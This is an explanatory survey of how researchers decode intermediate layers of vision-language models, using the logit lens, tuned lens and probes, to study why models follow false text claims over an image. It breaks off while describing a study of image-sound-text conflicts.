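# Layer-by-layer decoding of vision-language models given false claims about an image

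## How a middle layer of a vision-language model can be read

A vision-language model, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. When the text in a prompt is wrong about the image, many models answer in line with the text. To find out why, researchers convert the numbers a model has computed partway through its layers into words, one layer at a time.

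Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe one such failure in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*. The image shows a yellow banana next to brown doughnuts on a white plate. The accompanying text states that "the banana appears brown", and the question asks for the banana's main colour. The model, LLaVA-1.6, answers "brown". Here "yellow" is the *image answer*, the one the image supports, and "brown" is the *claimed answer*, the one the false statement supports.

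The model passes its input through a stack of layers, often around thirty, and only the last layer's result becomes a word. Although the model prints only "brown", it may have had the right answer first, meaning at an earlier layer. This is the case if the numbers at some middle layer rank "yellow" above "brown" and later layers reverse the order. Whether a researcher finds this ranking depends on the layer, the position in the prompt, and the method used to turn the numbers into words.

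### From the image to the answer position

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design for handling images, in which an image encoder divides the picture into patches of equal size and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence, with the image tokens before the text tokens.

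*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eight architectures that differ in how the image enters the model. Fuyu has no image encoder and projects the raw patches directly. Emu3 turns the image into discrete tokens from the same vocabulary as the text. Llama-3.2-Vision puts no image tokens in the sequence, and its text tokens get image information through separate cross-attention layers. A method that reads image tokens will therefore not work on every model, but all eight have a last prompt token that can be read.

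At each token position the model keeps one running vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Researchers call it the *residual stream*. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Zhang and colleagues write the update as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

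where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward part works on one position alone.

Because the layers' outputs are added together, whatever layer 10 contributes in favour of "yellow" for the banana is still in the sum at layer 25, unless a layer in between cancels it. "Yellow" can therefore lose its lead if later layers subtract from it, or if they add more to "brown" without changing "yellow".

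These models also use a causal mask, a rule that lets attention at each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, image tokens that come before the question therefore cannot take in anything from it. Likewise, a false sentence that follows the image cannot change the vectors at the image tokens. It can affect the answer only at later positions, in the text and at the end of the prompt.

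A language model predicts the next token at each position, so the final vector at the last token of the prompt, the *answer position*, determines the first word of the reply. In a chat model, this token is usually part of a marker that opens the model's turn, rather than the last word of the question. To get a word from the final vector, the model multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix that produces one score, or *logit*, for each entry in the vocabulary.

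*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which image information can reach the answer position, direct and text-mediated. On the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens pick up the information first, and the last token reads it from them. Either way, the transfer takes some number of layers, so if an early layer shows no sign of "yellow" at the answer position, the colour information may still be at another position.

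Some researchers read the image tokens themselves. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, convert each patch's vector into words to see, for example, which patches the model associates with "cat". The resulting map shows what the model has encoded about each region, but not which answer it is likely to give. The answer position is the natural place to look for that.

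### The logit lens

The *logit lens* treats a middle layer of a model as if it were the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *Interpreting GPT: the logit lens*, which applied it to GPT-2, a language model without vision.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show exactly what this shortcut leaves out. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the model's final logits are a function of the vector at any layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

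$$\text{final logits} = W_U \, \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, Norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before it, and each $F_k$ is the whole contribution of one later layer. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)\big)$$

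For the banana the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the whole prompt through the model once, and save the vector at the answer position after, say, layer 15.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation. This brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a weight that the model learned in training.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding, which gives a logit for "yellow", a logit for "brown" and one for every other vocabulary entry.
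4. Apply the softmax: raise $e$ to the power of each logit, then divide by the total, so that the results are probabilities that add up to one.

Repeating this at every layer gives two curves, one for each colour, and the question is whether and where they cross. Only the difference between the two logits matters for that, because the softmax divides both by the same total:

$$\log \frac{p_\ell(\text{yellow})}{p_\ell(\text{brown})} = z_\ell(\text{yellow}) - z_\ell(\text{brown})$$

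where $z_\ell$ stands for the logit at layer $\ell$. If "yellow" had a logit of 12 and "brown" a logit of 10, "yellow" would be about 7.4 times as probable. That would still not make it the most probable word. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and at a middle layer both colours may be far down the list, with "yellow" merely less far down than "brown". A lead over the claimed answer is thus a weaker finding than first place in the vocabulary.

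The normalisation and the choice of tokens can both change the outcome. The formula that Li and colleagues print for their layer-by-layer readout omits the normalisation and applies the unembedding directly to the hidden state. If a researcher skips the normalisation in practice, the learned weights on the coordinates drop out, and the order of two words can change along with their probabilities. The choice of tokens matters because the answer position predicts only one token. Vankadaru and DuTell, for instance, compare the first token of each answer, which works for "yellow" and "brown" but would fail for "light blue" and "light green" if both began with the same token.

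All layers add to one vector, so training somewhat favours using the same coordinates throughout, which is a reason to expect sensible words from this procedure. Training does not force layers to share coordinates, however, and a middle layer may store a colour in a form that the unembedding does not pick up.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the *tuned lens* in 2023 to deal with that mismatch. It is a logit lens with a correction in front:

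$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ make up a separate affine map for each layer, which can rotate, stretch and shift vectors but not bend straight lines into curves. The matrix converts the coordinates used at layer $\ell$ into the ones the unembedding uses. The vector approximates what the later layers add on average. Leaving it out would amount to assuming that this average is zero, which is arbitrary.

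The model itself stays frozen while the researchers fit the map. They choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{KL}\big( p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell \big) \Big]$$

averaged over many stretches of ordinary text $x$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, is zero when the two distributions agree on every word $v$ and grows as they part. Training starts from the identity map, which is to say from the plain logit lens.

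The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. At layer 15, the logit lens shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing, while the tuned lens gives the best prediction of the final output that an affine map can make from that layer alone. A lead for "yellow" under the tuned lens means that, judging from ordinary text, a vector like this one usually results in the output "yellow", although in this case the model produced "brown".

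The correction requires training a map for every layer of every model. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained these maps for three language-only models. Other lenses have followed, and *iLens* (2026) compares two of them, J-Lens and iLens, with the logit lens on 14 vision-capable models.

### How a linear probe differs

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to detect some property. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, use one to tell questions with a false detail from questions without one. At each layer they take the vector at the last token and fit

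$$P(\text{misleading} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w_\ell^{\top} h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ come from training on labelled examples.

A lens uses the model's own unembedding to give a probability for every word in the vocabulary. A probe instead gives a probability for a label that the researcher picked in advance, which can be something the model never puts into words. The logit lens needs no training, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, and the probe is trained on the researcher's labels. A probe can therefore succeed by using information in the vector that plays no part in the model's answer, and the Bau Lab warns in its notes that probe results may not reflect how the model does its own task.

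A lens, by contrast, can miss information that is already present in a layer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a step called "opinion registration", in which a user's stated view enters the last token's residual stream before it resembles an answer. The logit lens cannot show the view at that stage, but a probe with the right labels might.

### Four kinds of conflict

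The banana prompt contains *false context*, which is a description of the image with a wrong detail. Li and colleagues wrote their descriptions in pairs that differ in one statement, so the same image and question can come with a true or a false description. Their question about the banana is open-ended, and the image answer is a content word, "yellow". Other tests use yes-or-no questions. If the question were "Is the banana brown?", the image answer would be "no", and the lens comparison would be between "no" and "yes". Neither word names a colour, so a lead for "no" could also come from a general bias towards that word.

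In a *user opinion* conflict, the false statement is a person's view of the answer. Feng and colleagues write "I think the answer might be", followed by a wrong option, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, use "I believe the right answer is B". Both studies concern language models without images. The equivalent for the banana would be "What colour is the banana? I think the answer might be brown." The image answer is again "yellow", or the letter of the option that contains it. This kind of conflict differs from the others because agreeing might please someone, whereas a false caption doesn't indicate which answer the user prefers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to abandon a correct output for one that the user appears to prefer.

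A *false premise* is a wrong detail that a question assumes while asking about something else. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a young man in a film clip wears a maroon polo shirt. The question refers to "the younger man wearing a blue polo shirt" and asks for the colour of a woman's dress. Four of the answer options are colours, and two more state that a visual or an audio detail in the question is incorrect. The image-consistent answer is that a visual detail is incorrect. "Red" counts as a failure, even though the dress is red. The lens is harder to use here because there is no pair of rival colours to compare. A middle-layer lead for "red" does not show whether the model detected the error about the shirt.

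In a *memory conflict*, the image departs from what the model learned in training, as with the blue banana in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026). The prompt doesn't need a false statement and can simply be "What colour is this banana?" The image answer is the content word "blue", and the competing *memory answer* is "yellow", the colour the model learned to associate with bananas. Vankadaru and DuTell give the example of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the usual parrot, and *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) creates such conflicts by altering the colour or size of everyday objects. When the banana is yellow, image and memory support the same word, so an early lead for "yellow" could come from either.

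### Three readings

Li and colleagues hold that the model forms the image answer and then loses it. In this pattern, *late override*, the image answer leads at a middle layer and the claimed answer replaces it in later layers. On the banana prompt, the curve for "yellow" would run above the curve for "brown" through the middle of the network and drop below it before the end. The model would have had the information it needed, and the error would arise in the last layers.

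Other researchers doubt that one such account fits all models and prompts. They hold that the depth at which the network resolves the conflict varies, as does whether the image or the text wins. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) attributes the outcome to two factors: how uncertain the model is about the image alone compared with the text alone in each case, and which of the two it tends to favor when it is equally uncertain about both. The same model could then produce different curves for a sharp photograph of a banana and a dim one, and two models could produce different curves for the same photograph. In some cases, "yellow" might not lead at any layer.

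Nguyen and colleagues argue instead that the model represents the mismatch between text and image without turning it into an answer, which they call a "Representation-Action Gap". In the banana example, a probe could pick out the prompts with the false sentence even if neither "yellow" nor any word of objection ranked first at any layer. In that case, the later layers would have no earlier answer to override.

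## The view that the right answer is formed and then overridden

The first evidence for late override came from ordinary image captioning, with no false claims in the prompt. Captioning models often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, asked whether a model that makes this error never recognised the real objects, or recognised them at an earlier layer and lost them before the output.

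The researchers first trained linear probes, one for each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model received an image and a sentence stating that the image contains some object, and each probe was trained to predict from the last hidden state whether the object was there. The best probe was right about 80% of the time, although the models named many absent objects in their own captions. Probes on earlier layers did better than those on the last layers.

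Since a probe can use information that the model doesn't, the second experiment decoded the layers with the model's own output matrix. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs. Wherever a caption named an object that wasn't in the photograph, the researchers cut the text off just before that word, for example after "Additionally, there is a", and checked which next word was most probable at each layer. In one example, "umbrella" and "blue" are true of the picture and have high probabilities from layer 18. The false words "bird" and "green" become likely only around layer 30, where the probabilities of the true words drop sharply. Across the sample, a true word most often had a higher probability than the false one at layers 20 to 28.

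When Wang and colleagues removed the image, 91.05% of the false words were still among the model's likely continuations. They suspect that the model's general knowledge suppresses information from the image. Their sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they kept only cases in which a true word was still a candidate at the final layer. In the middle layers, 20 to 28, the most probable candidate was a true word only 61.69% of the time. They built a decoding method called DeCo on these findings, and later papers use that name for the work.

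In these captions, the wrong word came from the model's own priors. Li and colleagues applied the idea to prompts in which a false description supplies the wrong word. This required questions for which they knew both the correct answer from the image and the answer given by the false description.

### Conflict-VQA

Conflict-VQA, a test set built for the study from existing photographs and questions, covers six types of question: whether an object is present, its colour, its other attributes, how many there are, where something is, and what someone is doing. Each type has its own rule for generating the false answer. For a counting question "two" might become "three", for a position question left becomes right, and for a presence question the false description mentions something that is not in the photograph.

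GPT-4o then wrote two descriptions of each scene, each three to five sentences long and identical except for one statement. One pair describes a man in a black shirt standing in a kitchen. His hair "appears to be gray" in the true version and "blonde" in the false one. Two researchers checked every item and removed about 8%, which left 5,969.

For the layer analysis, Li and colleagues kept only the items that a model answered correctly in all five trials with the true description. If a model cannot make out the man's hair, its answers about his hair are not evidence about whether it overrides a right answer.

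| Model | Correct with true description | Correct with false description | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 39.6% | 2,017 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7% | 36.2% | 1,212 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9% | 42.4% | 2,506 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2% | 65.6% | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3% | 75.6% | 5,252 |

The false statement costs Qwen3-VL almost 16 percentage points and LLaVA-1.5 only 2.5, but LLaVA-1.5 gets most questions wrong even with the true description.

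The true description states the answer, so a model could pass all five trials of this filter by copying "gray" from the text without using the image. Some of the failures that Li and colleagues analyse may therefore still be failures of perception. Asking the question with no description would have tested more directly whether the model can perceive the detail.

The layer readout can partly make up for this. If the image answer appears nowhere in a false prompt and still leads at a middle layer, the lead must come from the image or from the model's priors. The hair item doesn't meet that condition, because both descriptions also mention gray walls.

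### Measuring the reversal

Li and colleagues sort the remaining items into three groups: correct answers with the true description, correct answers with the false one, and failures, in which the model followed the false description. At each layer $\ell$ they decode the answer position and compute the *Modal Dominance Ratio* (MDR):

$$\mathrm{MDR}^{(\ell)} = \log \frac{p_\ell(\text{image answer})}{p_\ell(\text{claimed answer})}$$

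MDR is zero when the two answers are equally probable, positive when the image answer is more probable, and negative when the claimed answer is more probable. A value of 0.7 means the image answer is about twice as probable as the claimed one.

On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average MDR stays positive at every layer for both groups of correct answers. For the failures, it is positive through the early and middle layers and turns negative in the late ones. An average can cross zero even if many of the individual curves never do, so the researchers also measure the shift for each item.

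They start by finding the layer at which the model begins to settle on an answer. Entropy measures how widely a layer spreads its probability over the vocabulary. It is high when thousands of words share the probability and close to zero when one word has nearly all of it. The *stability onset* is the layer where entropy drops most from the layer before:

$$L_{\text{start}} = \arg\max_\ell \big[ H^{(\ell-1)} - H^{(\ell)} \big], \qquad H^{(\ell)} = -\sum_w p_\ell(w) \log p_\ell(w)$$

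Across their models it falls between 25% and 40% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 8 to 13 of 32.

From that layer onwards they look for the sharpest change between neighbouring layers. They measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p_\ell \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p_{\ell+1} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_\ell + p_{\ell+1})$$

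The *transition layer* is the layer where this number is largest. Its median position is 75% of the way through the network, but it varies considerably from item to item.

A sharp change does not by itself signal a mistake. The divergence spikes at similar depths in the failures and in the items with a true description. What differs is which answer gains, and the researchers capture this with the change in MDR across the transition:

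$$\Delta \mathrm{MDR} = \overline{\mathrm{MDR}}_{\text{after}} - \overline{\mathrm{MDR}}_{\text{before}}$$

Each bar is an average over the layers on that side of the transition. If "yellow" had an average MDR of 2 before the transition and −1 after it, the change would be −3, a shift toward the text. The change is negative in 85% of the failures. It is positive in 89% of the correct answers under a false description and in 91% of those under a true one. The late layers usually strengthen the image answer when the model gets the question right, so always reading the answer from a middle layer would discard useful processing.

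The 85% figure is the share of failures in which the claimed answer gained on the image answer, whether or not the image answer led first. An item where "brown" led throughout, and by more at the end, would also count. Li and colleagues write only that the image answer led first and then lost in "many" failures. Some of the difference between failures and successes also results from sorting the items by final answer, because the layers after the transition include the one that produces that answer.

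### The banana, layer by layer

The banana prompt is an example of a full reversal in LLaVA-1.6. In the false description, the banana is brown and its colour matches the doughnuts. The description does not contain the word "yellow".

MDR is positive from the early layers and peaks around layer 15, where "yellow" has its largest lead over "brown". By layers 19 to 21, "yellow" also ranks first in the whole vocabulary, so the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped there. After layer 21, the transition layer, MDR falls below zero and stays there, "brown" takes first place, and "yellow" drops to about tenth.

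The example is less helpful for showing where the two words come from. The model could also get "yellow" from memory, since bananas are usually yellow, and "brown" from the photograph, which contains something brown. An image with an unusual answer, such as a blue banana described as brown, would better distinguish the influence of the image from that of memory.

### Other models

The trajectories, the percentages and the banana case all come from LLaVA-1.6-7B. Because CALRD, a decoder that mixes transition-layer scores back into the final ones, raises accuracy on all five models, Li and colleagues suggest that late override is not specific to one architecture. This indirect evidence suggests that the middle layers of the other models contain something useful, but a decoder could help even if the answer supported by the image never scored highest at any layer.

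LLaVA-1.6 may also be an especially favourable model for this theory. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlight and Shadow*, measured object recognition layer by layer in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the series that includes LLaVA-1.6, without giving the models false statements. Accuracy peaks at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5 and then drops by 4.45%, while in LLaVA-NeXT it peaks at layer 17 and drops by 11.12%. The hallucination rate falls fairly steadily through the layers of LLaVA-1.5 but rises again in the deeper layers of LLaVA-NeXT. If the same pattern holds when the models are given false descriptions, late override should be weaker in LLaVA-1.5.

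A similar reversal appears outside the LLaVA family, in a visual illusion. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B a picture of a short slanted line that points to the topmost of eleven dots. People tend to pick a dot nearer the middle of the column, and so does the model. The researchers began the model's reply with a fixed phrase and applied the logit lens to each of the model's 64 layers. After "The line would hit the", the correct digit "1" is the leading candidate around layers 35 to 45, with a probability of 0.4 to 0.5, but "5" replaces it in the late layers. After "The topmost dot is the", "1" remains the leading candidate and ends with a probability of 0.94.

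The prompt contained no false claim, so a late reversal can occur without one. But this result comes from one image, and its correct answer is a digit that a model might favour for other reasons. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a correct dot in the middle of the column.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) provides the broadest figures, using yes-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Among the wrong answers, at least one middle layer had ranked the right answer first in 74.5% of cases for LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% for InternVL3. The signal was strongest about a third of the way through the network in LLaVA-1.5, halfway through in Qwen2.5-VL and two-thirds of the way through in InternVL3.

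Almost all of the apparent late overrides in these figures involve a single word, "yes". A middle layer had ranked "yes" first in 95 to 100% of the cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but had ranked "no" first in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that tend to rank "yes" first whatever the picture shows would produce the same result. Zhang also found that transplanting middle-layer vectors from correctly answered items almost never changed the output.

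On the presence questions, the same bias would work against Li and colleagues, because their instructions to GPT-4o make "yes" the answer that fits the false claim and "no" the answer that fits the image. An early lead for "no" on those questions would be harder to dismiss.

### Why the late layers would favour the text

Li and colleagues hypothesize that late override comes from an imbalance in training, though their experiments do not test this. The language model learns from far more text than image-text pairs before it becomes part of a vision-language model. In the next stage, visual instruction tuning, it learns to answer questions about images, usually with the image encoder frozen. The deeper layers would then keep the patterns they learned from text.

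*When Language Overrules* (2025) describes the same imbalance, in which language models are trained on trillions of text tokens and vision encoders on a smaller corpus. This could explain a general preference for text, but not why that preference would prevail only in the late layers. To explain that, Li and colleagues point to different layers doing different jobs.

Part of the support for this view comes from *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which blocked access to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention made no difference in the first two layers, but in layers 9 to 15 it lowered accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, from 61.95% to 54.09%. Removing image information from the deep layers, 26 to 32, while the model was writing its answers had almost no effect, with the score on another benchmark, MM-Vet, going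 from 31.2 to 31.1. On this account, little new evidence for "yellow" arrives after the middle layers, although the evidence those layers have already added remains in the residual stream.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in the same model. It estimates how much of the information behind a prediction comes only from the image and how much only from the text. The image-only part peaks in the first two layers and then decays, and the text-only part rises sharply from about layer 19. But according to the paper, the model has already converted the visual evidence into a language-like form by this stage. The rise in the text-only part therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the information about the banana's colour.

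Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, looked for the part of a layer that overrides the right answer. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 50 yes-no questions, of which it got 40 right and 10 wrong, and measured how much each part of each layer raised the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. Summed over the layers, attention favoured the right answer by 1.2 when the model was correct and by 0.8 when it was wrong. The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 favoured the right answer by 8.4 when the model was correct, but favoured the wrong answer by 3.5 when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues conclude that these feed-forward parts are the source of the language habits.

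That conclusion rests on only ten wrong answers, and the account can't apply unchanged to false descriptions. The claim that the banana is brown appears earlier in the prompt, and only attention can move it to the answer position. Attention at some layer must therefore do this for the claim to affect the answer, even if feed-forward parts then amplify it.

Other evidence puts more of the blame on the image-text training itself. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) measures how much visual instruction tuning raises the probability of an answer, once with the image in the prompt and once without it:

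$$G(c) = \log p_{\text{now}}(\text{answer} \mid c) - \log p_{\text{start}}(\text{answer} \mid c)$$

Here $p_{\text{start}}$ is the model's probability before this training and $p_{\text{now}}$ is its probability at some point during it. The input $c$ is the text and the image for one gain, and the text alone for the other. If the model were learning to rely on the image, the gain with the image should grow faster. The two gains rise almost together, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the text. In preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the gain for the better responses was even larger with the text alone than with the image included.

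If late override comes from too little image-text training, more of that training should weaken it. But more of the same kind may not help if the training itself teaches the model to rely on the text. Testing this would mean training otherwise identical models on different data mixtures and decoding each model's layers. Li and colleagues leave such controlled experiments to future work.

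## The view that the outcome is settled at different depths in different models and cases

Li and colleagues traced late override layer by layer in only one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. Researchers who varied the prompts or compared models have found some failures in which the claimed answer leads from an early layer onward, and others in which the leading answer changes more than once.

### Varying the difficulty of the image and the text

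The main experiment in *When Modalities Conflict* uses coloured shapes on a white canvas. The model has to name the colour of one shape, and a sentence in the prompt gives the wrong colour. That shape appears alone in the easiest images, while in the hardest it fills 4 to 6% of the picture alongside 70 other shapes, most of which overlap it.

The false sentence also varies in difficulty. The direct version states that the triangle is blue. A harder one states that the triangle has the same colour as a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue. The hardest compares the triangle's colour to something like a morpho butterfly's wings, so the model has to supply "blue" from memory. None of the other shapes has the false colour, so the claimed answer can't come from the picture, whereas in the banana example it could come from the brown doughnuts.

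To find out how hard an item is for a particular model, the researchers asked the question with the text alone and again with the image alone. Each time they computed the entropy of the answer token, which is low when the model is confident. *Relative uncertainty* is the difference between the two entropies divided by their average:

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)})}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}}$$

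Here $H^{(t)}$ is the entropy with only the text and $H^{(v)}$ the entropy with only the image. Relative uncertainty lies between −2 and 2 and is negative when the model is more confident about the text. If the banana prompt had a text entropy of 0.2 and an image entropy of 0.6, relative uncertainty would be −1. If a dim photograph raised the image entropy to 1.8, it would be −1.6.

The researchers tested six models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL series. To compare how often each model follows the text, they kept only items that it answered correctly both from the text alone and from the image alone. This filter tests perception more directly than the one in Conflict-VQA.

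In all six models, the probability of following the text falls steadily as relative uncertainty rises. A model's *balance point* is the relative uncertainty at which it follows each source half the time. This point is below zero for the Qwen-VL models, so they tend to follow the image even when they are somewhat less confident about it than about the text. For the LLaVA models, it is near zero or above.

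Ranking two models by balance point can give a different order from ranking them by how often they follow the image. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL across the dataset, but Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point. Qwen2-VL was more confident about the image on more of the items, which raised its count.

### Counting changes of lead

The researchers then used a version of the logit lens to record the top-ranked word at each layer. They counted an *oscillation* whenever the top word changed from the image answer to the claimed answer or back, ignoring unrelated words in between. For the banana, the sequence "yellow", "the", "brown" contains one oscillation. They called a case ambiguous if its relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the model's balance point, and clear otherwise.

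LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 oscillations in ambiguous cases and 0.71 in clear ones. In a control condition, the false sentence described a different object, for example "The triangle is blue" when the question was about a red square. Every model had few oscillations in this condition, with LLaVA-1.5-7B averaging 0.35. A second colour word in the prompt is therefore not enough to produce many oscillations.

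A single late override would count as one oscillation. Ambiguous prompts averaged 1.43 oscillations, so some had at least two, more than a single override would produce. Clear cases averaged 0.71, so at least 29% had none. The others could still include late overrides, because the count doesn't show the direction of a change or the layer where it happened.

In clear cases, the logit difference between the two answers shows one taking a firm lead in the early to middle layers and keeping it. When the text is the easier source, the leading answer is the one the text falsely claims, so there is no late reversal.

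In ambiguous cases, the difference between the two scores stays close to zero for many layers. Small fluctuations can then change which score is higher, so the oscillations may not reflect the indecision that the researchers infer from them. The count of oscillations also treats the loss of a slight lead like the loss of a large one, whereas the Modal Dominance Ratio would distinguish between them.

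One example pairs a single image with all three versions of the false sentence. With the direct version, the claimed answer took the lead quickly. With the intermediate version, the difference between the claimed answer and the image answer hovered around zero, and with the hardest version the image answer won decisively. The model and image were the same each time, so the wording of the claim changed both the answer and how it developed across the layers.

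An indirect claim may also take more layers to process, because the model has to infer "blue" from the butterfly before "blue" can compete with the colour in the image. The claimed answer could then rise late only because it took longer to compute. That explanation is less likely for Conflict-VQA, where the descriptions usually state the false detail outright.

Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, also found that a single model, LLaVA-OV-7B, resolved conflicts in different ways on different inputs. The attention patterns associated with detecting a conflict and with resolving it diverged at different stages of the network.

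### LLaVA and Qwen on the same conflicts

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (He, AL-Dweikat and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on CLEVR-CONFLICT, a set of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of the conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that LLaVA's answer is settled in the middle layers, while Qwen's leading answer flips sharply in the late layers.

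This is surprising, because the most detailed evidence for late override comes from LLaVA-1.6. The two results may conflict less than they seem. In the banana example the lead changes after layer 21 of 32, which could count as either middle or late. Li and colleagues also locate the transition by the sharpest change in the whole distribution, which can come after one answer has permanently taken the lead.

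The late flip in Qwen2.5-VL may not be a late override either, depending on which conflicts it occurs in. The model follows the image in about four out of five conflicts. A late flip in those cases would go from the claimed answer to the image answer, which means the late layers would be correcting an earlier error. In the remaining fifth, it would go from the image answer to the claimed answer, as late override predicts.

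An intervention gives some evidence about that remaining fifth. He and colleagues replaced the output of the feed-forward parts in the layers where each model settles on its answer. This changed the answer in 73.3% of the cases where Qwen had followed the text, compared with 23.4% for LLaVA. The claimed answer therefore usually depends on those feed-forward parts in Qwen. This is consistent with late override, but also with the claimed answer having led all along and these layers only keeping it ahead.

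He and colleagues attribute the gap between the two percentages to architecture, saying that the relevant processing is concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA. But the percentages refer to very different groups of items. If every answer that did not follow the image followed the text, the replacement changed about 14 of every 100 conflicts for Qwen and 21 for LLaVA. Qwen rarely follows the text, and when it does, the decision may often be close and easy to change. LLaVA follows the text in almost all conflicts, probably often by a wide margin.

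Further tests showed that the feed-forward parts favour the text only when the prompt contains a conflicting statement. He and colleagues conclude that these parts amplify a claim but can't produce the error on their own. This supports the idea that attention must first bring the false statement to the answer position. The findings also held for photographs from COCO, a large image collection, so they don't depend on artificial scenes.

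### Models that also process sound

Two studies that include audio find still other patterns, though neither tests a false description of an image. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts between a video and its soundtrack, such as a video of a barking dog with engine noise. The model, VideoLLaMA2-7B, has to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the two match.

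The researchers applied the logit lens to 1,281 such conflicts to find the *snap layer*, the earliest layer after which the top-ranked word no longer changes. The snap layer averaged 25.5, give or take one, in a 28-layer network. The answer had little probability before layer 18.

This shows a late decision, but not that the model favored a different answer earlier. If neither "Yes" nor "No" has much probability at layer 15, there is no earlier answer for the late layers to override. The model scored 51.7% on the matching task in a balanced test, close to chance, so it may never have detected whether sound and picture matched. In the set used for the layer analysis, all the items were conflicts and 92% of the correct answers were "No". The late snap layer could therefore be typical of how this model answers any yes-no question.

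Sudheer and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict and later ignores it. They removed attention heads one at a time and found 21 in layers 15 to 18 whose removal raised the error rate by at least 0.01, or one additional error on the 100 test items. They describe the link between these heads and the late decision as correlational.

In their training experiments, fine-tuning the model in three ways shifted it from a slight preference for "Yes" to a strong one for "No", but the snap layer stayed at about 25.5 in all three versions. In this model, at least, the depth of the decision didn't depend on which answer the model preferred.

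In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 examples in which an image, a sound and a text conflict, such as by each indicating a different animal, and no source is more reliable than the others. They trained linear probes on two models to predict from the last prompt token whether the answer would follow the image, the sound or the text.

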